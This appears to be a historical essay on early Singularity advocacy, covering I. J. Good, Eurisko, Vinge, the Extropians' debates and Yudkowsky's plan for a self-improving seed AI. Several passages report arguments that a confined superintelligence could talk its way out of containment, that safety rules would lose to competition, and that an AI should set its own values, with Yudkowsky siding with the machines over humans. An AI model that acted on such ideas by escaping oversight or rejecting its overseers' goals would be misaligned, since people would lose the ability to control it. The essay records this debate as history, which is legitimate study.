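# Early Singularity advocacy, 1996 to 2010: the plans to build a self-improving AI, the people behind them, and how their expected order of technologies compares with events

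## Self-improving machines, nanotechnology and the Singularity before 1996

Early Singularity advocacy was a small movement of writers and programmers, most of them on internet mailing lists, who from about 1996 tried to bring about an intelligence greater than any human's. They called the arrival of such an intelligence the Singularity, and some of them called themselves Singularitarians. Other people had been predicting superhuman machines for decades, but the advocates wrote plans for creating one, with target dates.

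In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) offered what he believed was the first complete sketch of a path to the Singularity. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005, and guessed that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would carry it through three years. The plan required artificial intelligence to come before nanotechnology, because Yudkowsky thought a war with nanotechnological weapons could kill everyone.

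His route was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence gained each time to make the next redesign, until it passes human ability. The general name for this process is recursive self-improvement. Very little of this was new in 2000. The argument that the process would lead to runaway growth in intelligence was four decades old, and a program that revised its own rules had won a national gaming tournament in 1981.

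### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the core idea of self-improving machines in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a report for IBM. He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the machines would determine whether it ended in utopia or extermination, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

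He gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

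Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

The third step leaves a gap, because a machine that designs better than people may not be able to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that a machine better than people at design can produce a better machine than any that people can produce. Since people produced the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine can produce one better than itself.

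The size of each improvement is still unspecified. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 points better on some scale of intelligence, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is ever more than 20 points better than the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his definition does not justify that certainty. The argument also requires machines to keep using their abilities. Good knew a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, and he answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers addresses the same worry by qualifying each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

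Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times that, though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

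A second kind of runaway depends on speed alone. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described it in 1985, and Chalmers calls it the speed explosion. If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work and machines take over the design, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years for infinitely many doublings, though physical limits would stop the process somewhere. Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other; for example, a mind can get faster without getting smarter. Later writers called the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI a "takeoff", which is "hard" if it takes hours to months and "soft" if it takes years or decades.

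Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He expected it to use a very large, massively parallel artificial neural network, which instructors would teach by reward and punishment, much as they would a child. Yudkowsky accepted Good's argument but did not adopt this approach. His planned seed AI required a great deal of original design and hand-written code, and he scorned the hope that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

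### Eurisko

The planners looked to Eurisko for evidence that a program could help improve itself. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived the program in 1976 and described it in *EURISKO* (1983). It used heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what is worth trying without guaranteeing a result. For example, one heuristic for finding extreme examples of a recursively defined concept was to take the base case of its definition.

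Lenat's previous program, AM, had explored mathematics by making small changes to pieces of Lisp code that each represented a mathematical concept. A surprising share of the changes produced interesting mathematics. AM eventually stopped making interesting discoveries, and Lenat thought this was because it kept entering new fields without finding new heuristics suited to them. The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as another field to explore. *The Nature of Heuristics*, an earlier report from the project, explains that heuristics are a convenient subject for a computer because a program can record and inspect its own behaviour, whereas it cannot run experiments in molecular biology.

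The first attempts failed because small random changes to the Lisp code of a useful heuristic almost always produced a useless one. Lenat concluded that AM had worked because its subject was mathematics, which is so closely related to Lisp that a small change to the code tends to make a small change to the mathematical idea. Lisp and heuristics are not related in this way, so he built a language in which a small change to the code would make a small change to the heuristic. Eurisko stored each heuristic as a "unit" with dozens of labelled slots, including a quick test of whether the rule might apply, a slower test of whether it did, and the action to take. Changing the entry in one slot usually produced a different rule that still made sense.

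Heuristics were units, as were mathematical concepts, ships and the slots themselves, so a heuristic that could alter a unit could also alter another heuristic. The program ran in three nested loops. It chose a topic, then a promising task within the topic, then a heuristic to apply to the task, and afterwards it reviewed what had happened. It also recorded how long its rules took to run, so if it had created a rule whose "quick" test was slower than the thorough one, it could detect and correct the fault. Lenat reports that this happened many times.

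Eurisko's best-known success came in a science fiction game called Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of warships within a budget and a thick book of rules. Eurisko designed ships, simulated battles, adjusted the fleets and fought again. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that it learned, for example, that armour against energy guns is easy to provide. Lenat entered the resulting fleet of many stationary, lightly armoured ships with many small weapons in the 1981 United States championship and won. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982, after the program found that it was allowed to destroy its own ships.

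The program's other showpiece was chip design. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, describes three experiments applying it to three-dimensional microelectronic devices, which a new laser technique had made it possible to manufacture. They reported some novel designs and design rules.

An account that a user posted on Hacker News, and that appears to be Lenat's own, says that Eurisko ran all night and that Lenat went through its output every morning, removing heuristics he judged invalid and rewarding those he liked. It gives Lenat about 60% of the credit for the Traveller victory and Eurisko about 40%, and says that neither could have won alone. The partnership was impressive, but Eurisko was far from a machine that improves without help.

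The failure most important to seed AI was in Eurisko's control code, which selected what to work on next. Lenat had made this code editable, like the rest of the program, so that Eurisko could improve it. He reports that the attempts always resulted in bugs, which he attributed to the program's inadequate understanding of programming and of how learning works. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to start in 2000, later defined a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", in an announcement that the Foresight Institute published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. By that definition, Eurisko was capable of some self-modification but fell far short of self-understanding.

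Yudkowsky nevertheless called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI and the only real attempt at an artificial mind. He found this comforting because it meant the field had no long record of failure. Outsiders had no good way to test the claim. According to LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, Eurisko's code did not become public until Lenat's death in 2023.

### Nanotechnology and uploading

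K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the case for molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed machines about the size of large molecules, called assemblers, that would follow a program to build objects atom by atom, whereas ordinary manufacturing cuts, melts and mixes material in bulk. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule in exactly the right position to bond to the object. Drexler argued that this was possible because the ribosomes in living cells already follow genetic instructions to build proteins. Assemblers could also copy themselves. If each made one copy every thousand seconds, a single machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Factories of assemblers could cheaply make almost anything, including medical devices that repair cells, enormously powerful computers, and weapons. A replicator that escaped control might also consume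 the living world, an accident that became known as "grey goo". Yudkowsky thought deliberate military use, or "nanowar", was much more likely and much deadlier.

Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy runs as a mind. The roboticist Hans Moravec described one way to do it in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can switch back and forth between the tissue and the simulation, and when the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the layer below. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's thinking continues in the computer. Uploading appeals to people who want to build a machine intelligence because they would only have to copy the brain's parts accurately,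 without understanding how intelligence works. Chalmers uses this idea to argue that human-level AI is possible. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave intelligently. Philosophers such as John Searle reply that a perfect imitation of a brain might have no mind. This objection matters much less for forecasting what the machine could do than it does for the patient.

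An early breakthrough in one of the two proposals could also bring the other forward, because nanotechnology would supply both the tools to scan a brain and the computers to run it on. Moravec's book also suggested that humanity might need to hurry towards artificial intelligence, despite its dangers, to survive other dangers, an idea the planners would make central.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, combined much of this into one forecast at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised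 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He saw four ways it could come about:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do so as a whole.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman.
- Biology might improve the human intellect directly.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge's dates assume that it would keep improving as steadily as it had in the preceding decades. He acknowledged that it might fall short. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge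 wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

But if the Singularity was possible, Vinge thought nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also doubted that confinement, which Drexler had proposed as a way to use superhuman machines safely, would work. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years of subjective time, and could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be effective would make it less capable, and competition would favour versions without them. He thought Good's ultraintelligent machine was about as likely to be an obedient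 tool of humans as humans are to be the tools of rabbits.

Vinge wrote that people would set the initial conditions and might make the outcome less hostile than it would otherwise be, although he admitted that the right nudge was hard to identify. He leaned towards reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people, which he called intelligence amplification. He argued that building up from a human mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments, and thought the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. The Singularitarians accepted that the Singularity was coming and that a small group could steer it, but Yudkowsky's plan favoured AI on the ground that it was easier to develop than enhanced humans.

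### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Vinge introduced the term "Singularity" in this sense in a 1983 opinion article, and by the 2000s people were using it for at least three different claims. Chalmers credits Yudkowsky with the standard classification of these claims, which dates from 2007.

The first claim, *accelerating change*, is that technology improves at an ever faster rate, along curves regular enough to extrapolate. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, and Vinge took him to mean this sort of ordinary progress. The second claim, the *event horizon*, is that we cannot predict what happens once minds greater than ours are making the decisions, just as an animal could not have predicted human history. Vinge himself emphasized this claim. The third, Good's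 *intelligence explosion*, is a claim about a mechanism.

People often treat the three ideas as one, but they do not fit together especially well. Technology could accelerate for a century with humans in charge throughout, and an AI could improve itself explosively in a decade when every other technology was stagnant. Anyone who extends Kurzweil's curves past the arrival of superhuman minds is predicting a period that Vinge considered unpredictable. Yudkowsky later complained on his website that "Singularity" had lost its narrow meaning, and that the kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

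*The Plan to Singularity* uses "Singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan relies on Good's mechanism to get there. In keeping with Vinge's horizon, its steps end when the AI can decide for itself what to do next.

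## The Extropians and the first Singularity activists, 1988 to 2000

Yudkowsky tried out his ideas on the Extropians, a movement that began in California in 1988 and spent the 1990s debating nanotechnology, uploading, life extension and artificial intelligence. In 1999 he started a separate mailing list for people who wanted to do something about the Singularity as well as discuss it.

### The Extropians

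Max More, a British philosophy student, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* as graduate students in Los Angeles. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, puts the first print run at 50 copies. The magazine's circle of readers led to an email list in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, which replaced the printed magazine in 1997. More and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the think tank IEET, dates its founding to 1992. It closed in 2006, when its board announced that the institute's mission was essentially complete.

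"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) used it for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and ability to improve. He applied the idea to his own name, changing it from Max O'Connor to Max More. *The Politics of Transhumanism* reports that he picked the surname to be "a constant reminder to keep moving forward."

*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, written within the movement by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists space development, smart drugs, artificial intelligence and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) among the Extropians' enthusiasms. Krieger and colleagues argued that cryonics gave a person some chance of living again, which cremation did not, so someone who signed up risked only the fee.

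Most Extropians were libertarians. Their reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* alongside the books by Drexler and Moravec. One of their founding principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that free markets organise society better than governments do. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported that the Extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air, and called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

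The FAQ gives about 2035 as the most common guess for the start of the Singularity and supports it with a calculation from 1998:

- A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second.
- A personal computer of the time managed about 2 × 10¹⁰, and a hundred of them cost as much as hiring one engineer.
- Those hundred machines therefore fell short of the engineer's brain by a factor of about 50,000.
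- If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, sixteen doublings, or 32 years, would close the gap.

This is an estimate of when the hardware would be cheap enough. It doesn't address who would write the software, and few Extropians were trying to write it. Even in 1999, *Wired* magazine described the group's favourite topics as life extension and a utopia built on genetic engineering, biochemistry and medicine. Owen (1999), in *Re: Wired Article*, quoted that description to the mailing list and had no objection to it.

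The list is the best evidence of what these people thought. One public archive holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. The contributors included Hal Finney, a cryptographer who later became one of the first users of Bitcoin, the economist Robin Hanson and the Australian writer Damien Broderick. The archive shows who argued for what and on which day, undistorted by memory. It is much less reliable as a count of who took part, because it includes someone who posted once in 1994 but not someone who read every message and never replied. It also omits private email and conversations at conferences. It probably makes the Extropians look more argumentative than they were, because people who agree with a message have little reason to answer it.

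### The 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Good, Drexler, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were among those who did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

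Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people were already using the word "singularity" for several different claims. Few of the commentators doubted that superintelligence was possible, so they mostly argued about how fast and how unpredictable the change would be.

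Max More accepted that someone would eventually build a human-level AI, but he did not think superintelligence would quickly follow. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and that cognitive scientists have not managed to use it to make themselves smarter. He also argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

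Hanson argued that anyone improving a mind will make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as the mind gets better. Students learn how to learn, but their productivity does not explode. IQ scores had risen for decades without accelerating, and engineers had used better and better computers to design chips without speeding up Moore's Law. He thought a single jump in intelligence would produce a single jump in output, and he saw no reason to expect faster growth afterwards.

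Vinge argued by analogy that change could be rapid. Humans can test ideas in their heads much faster than natural selection can test designs in the real world, and computers were starting to run simulations faster than people could. In a post titled *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson replied that most people would accept the transformation Vinge predicted if it took a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that it would take a few years, and Hanson thought Vinge had offered no analysis to support it.

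In the open discussion that followed, Hanson observed that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had sped up enormously over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Finney answered that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to matter, and that this would change within decades. Hanson allowed that the economy might then double every two years, but was not sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

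Hanson thought *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 as a teenager, came closest to a coherent argument for explosive growth of anything he had seen. The essay had Solomonoff's speed explosion start in about 2035, when computers would match human researchers if progress continued at its existing rate. Hanson replied that if progress worked this way, hiring twice as many chip designers would halve the time it takes to double a chip's speed, and nobody expected that. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was unrealistic and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. He thought actual progress would be faster, because it would include nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought.

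Yudkowsky then wrote that he also expected the Singularity because he thought he could build it. He said that with computing power equal to a human brain's and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. His post included no design that a reader could check. Hanson's objection was about how research usually goes, and Yudkowsky's confidence in his own research does little to answer it.

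The argument about unpredictability went better for the critics. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and have worked out a good deal about minds unlike their own. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, added that even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and the limits of computation. Finney thought even insects do better than the comparison suggests, since a butterfly correctly predicts that a large animal may be dangerous. Vinge kept his original intuition but admitted that a milder view had come to seem more plausible to him. He could imagine a superhuman with a conscious self much like a person's but extraordinarily good intuition.

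Bostrom objected on more practical grounds that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards one version of it. He thought people could know something, because a superintelligence would have whatever values its creators gave it, barring a serious mistake, and would reshape the world to fit them. In his view, it would not abandon those values for some nobler goal. Its only goal might be to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing.

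Yudkowsky did not want the builders to make what Bostrom considered their most important decision, the choice of the AI's goals. He expected a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what is truly good, and he thought fixed goals were dangerous because their meaning could drift. An AI told to "serve humans" might come to count robots as humans. He preferred goals that rested entirely on logic, so that an AI whose reasoning went wrong would stop. He also warned readers that his first loyalty was to the Singularity: "But if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He recognised that all this depended on moral questions having true answers, and that he could be "suicidally wrong" if they did not.

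Several commentators worried about the emotional appeal of the Singularity. More compared it to Christian hopes for the end of the world, and the novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of clever people expecting to transcend ordinary life. Vinge wrote that Yudkowsky's comments moved him and that this should make him careful, because many successful ideologies have included the claim, which Yudkowsky also made, that something is both good and inevitable. He added that such claims are sometimes true.

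Vinge also thought the Singularity might never happen, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. When he ranked the possibilities in mid-September, he put this one second, behind a very hard takeoff. He suggested a half-serious law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. By that law, a computer ten million times as powerful as some baseline would be only seven times as effective as one ten times as powerful as the baseline. He proposed watching how people build large systems. If they kept to conventional, deterministic engineering, he would bet on stagnation, but if they turned to unpredictable, almost biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming.

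He hoped to be wrong about the speed, since a slow takeoff would be much safer. His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two countries that each believed the first to build a superintelligence would win for good.

Hanson gave up on the exercise on 16 September. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. In the thread *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson had already told Yudkowsky that he wanted Vinge himself to defend the claims. Yudkowsky had replied that Vinge was busy and that a coherent defence by someone else also counted. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual for him to stand in for Vinge.

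### A list for activists

The Extropian Mark Potts, who also went by Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky wanted it to mean a person who works to bring one about.

In a post titled *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians about a new mailing list for such people. It opened on 11 April 1999, although its charter gives the month as March, apparently by mistake. The charter listed three common complaints about the Extropians' list: too little discussion of what to do now, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many bad posts.

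Its rules followed from the complaints. Yudkowsky approved every member, and applicants he did not know had to send him a proposed first post or other evidence that they belonged. He wanted people with time, brains, influence or money. Since the movement had more brains than money, he expected to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested. Most posts were to be announcements of projects, businesses or resources. A member could publish an article, another could respond, and the author could answer once. Anyone who wanted to continue then had to write a new article or take the argument back to the Extropians. Members who wanted to claim that "Singularitarians believe" something could hold a vote, and needed 80% support.

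The charter banned philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle, though members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. These rules are understandable after the 1998 debate, but they also excluded the disagreement in that debate that mattered most to anyone building an AI, which was whether the AI's values would turn out well without deliberate effort. Members were to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the author marked them public, so the charter is much better evidence of what Yudkowsky wanted from the list than of what its members did there.

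### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky defined the movement in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. Four of its nine principles define the term "Singularitarian", and the other five describe the typical member. He had tried to make all nine strict tests of who was a Singularitarian, but found that this required so many qualifications that most became dull.

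The four defining principles are:

- **Singularity.** A Singularitarian believes in some version of the event. Yudkowsky thought it should make little difference which version. A person who expects rapid economic growth to end poverty should plan in about the same way as one who expects nanocomputers to replace the planet.
- **Activism.** A Singularitarian acts to make the Singularity more likely. Yudkowsky treated this as a matter of degree, scoring people who help when a chance arises at 25%, those who look for chances at 50%, and those who plan and create them at 80%.
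- **Ultratechnology.** The Singularity is a natural event that people cause with technology. If you do something by pressing a button, it is technology, and if you do it by chanting a spell, it is magic. A new philosophy of life does not count as greater-than-human intelligence, because there has to be better hardware.
- **Globalism.** A Singularitarian wants a Singularity for everyone. Someone who hopes to be the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind is not one. A person may believe that the Singularity will exterminate humanity, provided that he expects to share that fate.

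The first principle is doubtful. Someone who agreed with Bostrom that the builders' choice of values decides the outcome would spend their time very differently from someone who thought that any superintelligence would be wise. The third principle partly answered the charge that Singularitarianism was a religion. Yudkowsky allowed religious motives as long as they stayed out of the engineering, and he wanted Singularitarians to treat anyone who let them in as a poser. This deals with people who expect a miracle, but it doesn't answer More and Brin's earlier criticism that the hope of transcendence can make a bad argument persuasive. A person can pass the button-pressing test and still make that mistake.

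The descriptive principles contain most of the argument for hurrying. Yudkowsky reasoned that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that it would be better to create the superintelligence first because it could have a conscience. He argued that waiting would not change this choice, while 150,000 people were dying every day.

Although Yudkowsky was very afraid of nanowar, he refused to try to delay nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to terrorists and rogue states, and that fear of one technology would spread to others, including AI. Some nanotechnologists believed that AI would destroy the world, so the AI and nanotechnology camps would both lose if each tried to suppress the other. He objected to stopping the development of dangerous technologies, but supported limits on their spread, as with nuclear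 weapons.

By the 2001 revision, Yudkowsky was less sure of the position he had taken in 1998. He still thought a superintelligence would probably be highly ethical, but he no longer assumed that its ethics would look like kindness to humans.

### Shock levels and the SL4 list

The *Principles* mention in passing that people at "Shock Levels One through Four" all despise Luddites, whom Yudkowsky placed at level minus two. The levels come from a scale he had published in 1999, which sorts people by the most extreme technology they can think about calmly.

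| Level | Ideas a person accepts calmly | Typical audience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology in everyday use | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers, readers of *Wired* |
| 2 | Medical immortality, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity and the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

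The scale was a guide for advocates. Yudkowsky advised them to introduce people to ideas no more than one level above their own, so an advocate could talk to a science fiction fan about uploading but should not begin with the Singularity. This is sensible advice about teaching, but the scale is a poor way to rank people's judgment because it measures how calmly they react to an idea, not how accurately they judge it. Hanson and More understood Vinge's Singularity well and doubted it for reasons they could explain.

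SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started around the beginning of 2001, was named after the top level. It was for people who already understood the basic ideas. It drew members from the same circle as the Extropians' list but concentrated on the Singularity. General arguments of the kind that the 1999 charter had forbidden were welcome, including arguments about how fast a takeoff would be and how to make an AI friendly.

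## The Plan to Singularity: a route to seed AI by 2010

The Singularitarians got a programme of work on 1 January 2000, the date Yudkowsky also put on the *Principles*. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message to the Extropians' list, announced a document of about 400 kilobytes on the technology, organisation and money needed to reach a Singularity by 2010.

Yudkowsky chose 2010 because he thought it was the probable deadline for building a seed AI before nanotechnological weapons arrived, but he said it was not the most likely date. In a March 1999 message, he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a seed AI and 2006 the most optimistic one for his own project. The plan was meant to bring the realistic date forward to 2010.

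His strategy was to give away an AI that helps people write software. Companies would adopt it to save money, programmers would improve it, and an industry would grow around it. The AI would eventually become good enough at programming to work on its own code, and a research team would turn the best version into a seed AI.

### Working backwards from the seed AI

The plan has fourteen stages, and Yudkowsky thought of the last ones first. In 1998 he had published *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which described a seed AI he called Elisson. Before dawn on 28 April 1999 he realised that he might be able to map the whole path to it. A programming language he was designing could lead to a program that rewrites its own code to run better, and that program to a Singularity.

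In June he told the Extropians' list that building Elisson would take a lot of computing power, volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and a computing community that wanted to do it. He worried about the supply of computing power because ordinary programs no longer needed the fastest chips, and if people stopped buying those chips, chip makers could not pay for new factories.

Planning backwards gives every stage a purpose, but it doesn't show that anyone can get from one stage to the next. Yudkowsky often admitted that he was unsure.

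### Aicore and its modules

Aicore was to be a free framework for programs that reason about a subject. Its core would hold general abilities, such as pursuing goals, analysing causes and spotting similarities. Knowledge of particular subjects would come in separate domain modules, which Yudkowsky called "domdules". Each domdule had to let the AI do four things. One of his examples was a module for analysing a company's cash flow, where they might work like this:

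- *Represent.* The module has data structures that mirror the things in its domain, such as payments, dates and accounts.
- *Notice.* Small pieces of code attach simple facts to those structures, for example that one payment is late or that two payments look alike.
- *Understand.* The AI connects these facts to causes and goals. A late payment matters because the company needs the money for wages.
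- *Invent.* The AI starts from a goal and designs something that meets it, such as a payment schedule that never leaves the account empty.

The developer would write the cash-flow module and label its functions, and the core would supply planning, prediction and other general skills. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies in another domain could look for them in cash flow after a little experience. An English module would let a manager ask it questions.

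The most important module was the one for source code. People have a visual cortex for images but nothing similar for programs, and Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind person painting pixel by pixel. So he wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex". Businesses would pay for a program that could find faults in code, and an AI would need the same ability in order to improve itself.

### Flare

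Flare was the proposed programming language. The Singularity Institute (2001) described it as the first "annotative" language. Such a language keeps a program, its data and ideally its running state in XML, which wraps each item of information in a named tag. According to *Idioms of Flare*, the first principle of an annotative language is that adding data to an object should not damage the data already there, even if the object's author never expected the addition. For example, if a program records a price of 20 and another programmer later adds a tag for the currency, old code that looks only for the price still works. An object in C++ or Java has no room for such an addition, and inserting an item into a Lisp list can change what the list means.

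This principle connected Flare to Aicore. An Aicore program would notice things by attaching facts to a data structure. If programs are also data structures that accept new facts, the AI can notice things about programs, including its own, in the same way.

In July 2001, Yudkowsky and others argued by email over whether this required XML. Yudkowsky wanted a tree whose parts could carry information about themselves, and thought Lisp's lists were too flat. One person replied that Lisp lists are no flatter than XML, and that Lisp can generate new programs with much simpler machinery. This is a strong objection, because Lenat had built Eurisko's units and slots on top of Lisp, which shows that the language could already support annotation when a programmer wanted it.

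### From programming aid to seed AI

The first stage was Flare Zero, a simplified version of the language with 50% to 80% of the functions Yudkowsky wanted. It would be especially good for turning rules written for people, such as regulations, into programs. He preferred to begin with it because it was much easier to build and explain than an AI, and he could hand it to any competent and creative programmer. An early success would also bring contacts and credibility.

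The second stage, Aicore One, was the first AI. Yudkowsky also called it Chrystalyn because it would be "crystalline", meaning that programmers would write its basic functions by hand and people could read directly what each one meant. It would modify itself at least as much as Eurisko could, but it would not be able to redesign its own architecture or learn new domains independently. He expected the first versions to be slow and use a lot of memory. They might find bugs, convert data between formats, or move programs from one operating system to another. He planned to write Aicore One in Python until Flare was ready.

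Flare One would be the complete language. It would put Aicore into the code editor, where the AI could help with debugging and apply a change throughout a large program. The same release would include support for several processors at once, which the plan lists as a separate stage. Yudkowsky thought a parallel program might run ten times slower than an ordinary one on a single processor. He wanted programmers to experiment with parallel code anyway, and manufacturers to start selling home computers with sixteen processors.

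At least a year later, Flare Two would build the AI into the language itself. Programmers rely on libraries of ready-made functions, such as those for reading a database. In Flare Two each library would become a domdule, with labels describing to the AI what every function does and what people use it for. A programmer could then state a goal and leave the AI to call the right functions, and the AI could detect when someone had used one wrongly. Programs would also be easier to debug, because the reasons for their design would no longer exist only in the programmer's head.

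Aicore Two was a rewrite of the AI in Flare that included the most popular modules. Its release would include the Planetary AI Pool, a store of heuristics and modules shared by AIs around the world. If one word processor learned to offer the date to users who make regular entries in a document, others could download the rule and try it. Yudkowsky hoped the Pool would devote a huge amount of computing power to small improvements in code. He also worried that all the interesting results would arrive in the first two days, leaving nobody a reason to take part.

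The next stage, scalable software, was meant to give people a reason to keep buying faster computers. Software is scalable if more computing power makes it do its task better as well as faster. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If word processors improved in the same way, ordinary customers would finance the factories that made chips for supercomputers.

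Yudkowsky considered the self-optimizing compiler the first exciting stage, and he credited the idea to Dan Clemmensen. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions for a machine. By this point, programmers would have built a large library of modules that notice facts about programs, and the AI would use them as follows:

1. It learns to follow the logic of Flare programs and to translate other languages into Flare.
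2. It learns to turn machine instructions back into source code with sensible names and comments.
3. It learns to write machine instructions that do what a Flare program does, as fast as a C++ program would.
4. It applies these skills to its own code, so that it can inspect every part of itself and make every part run faster.

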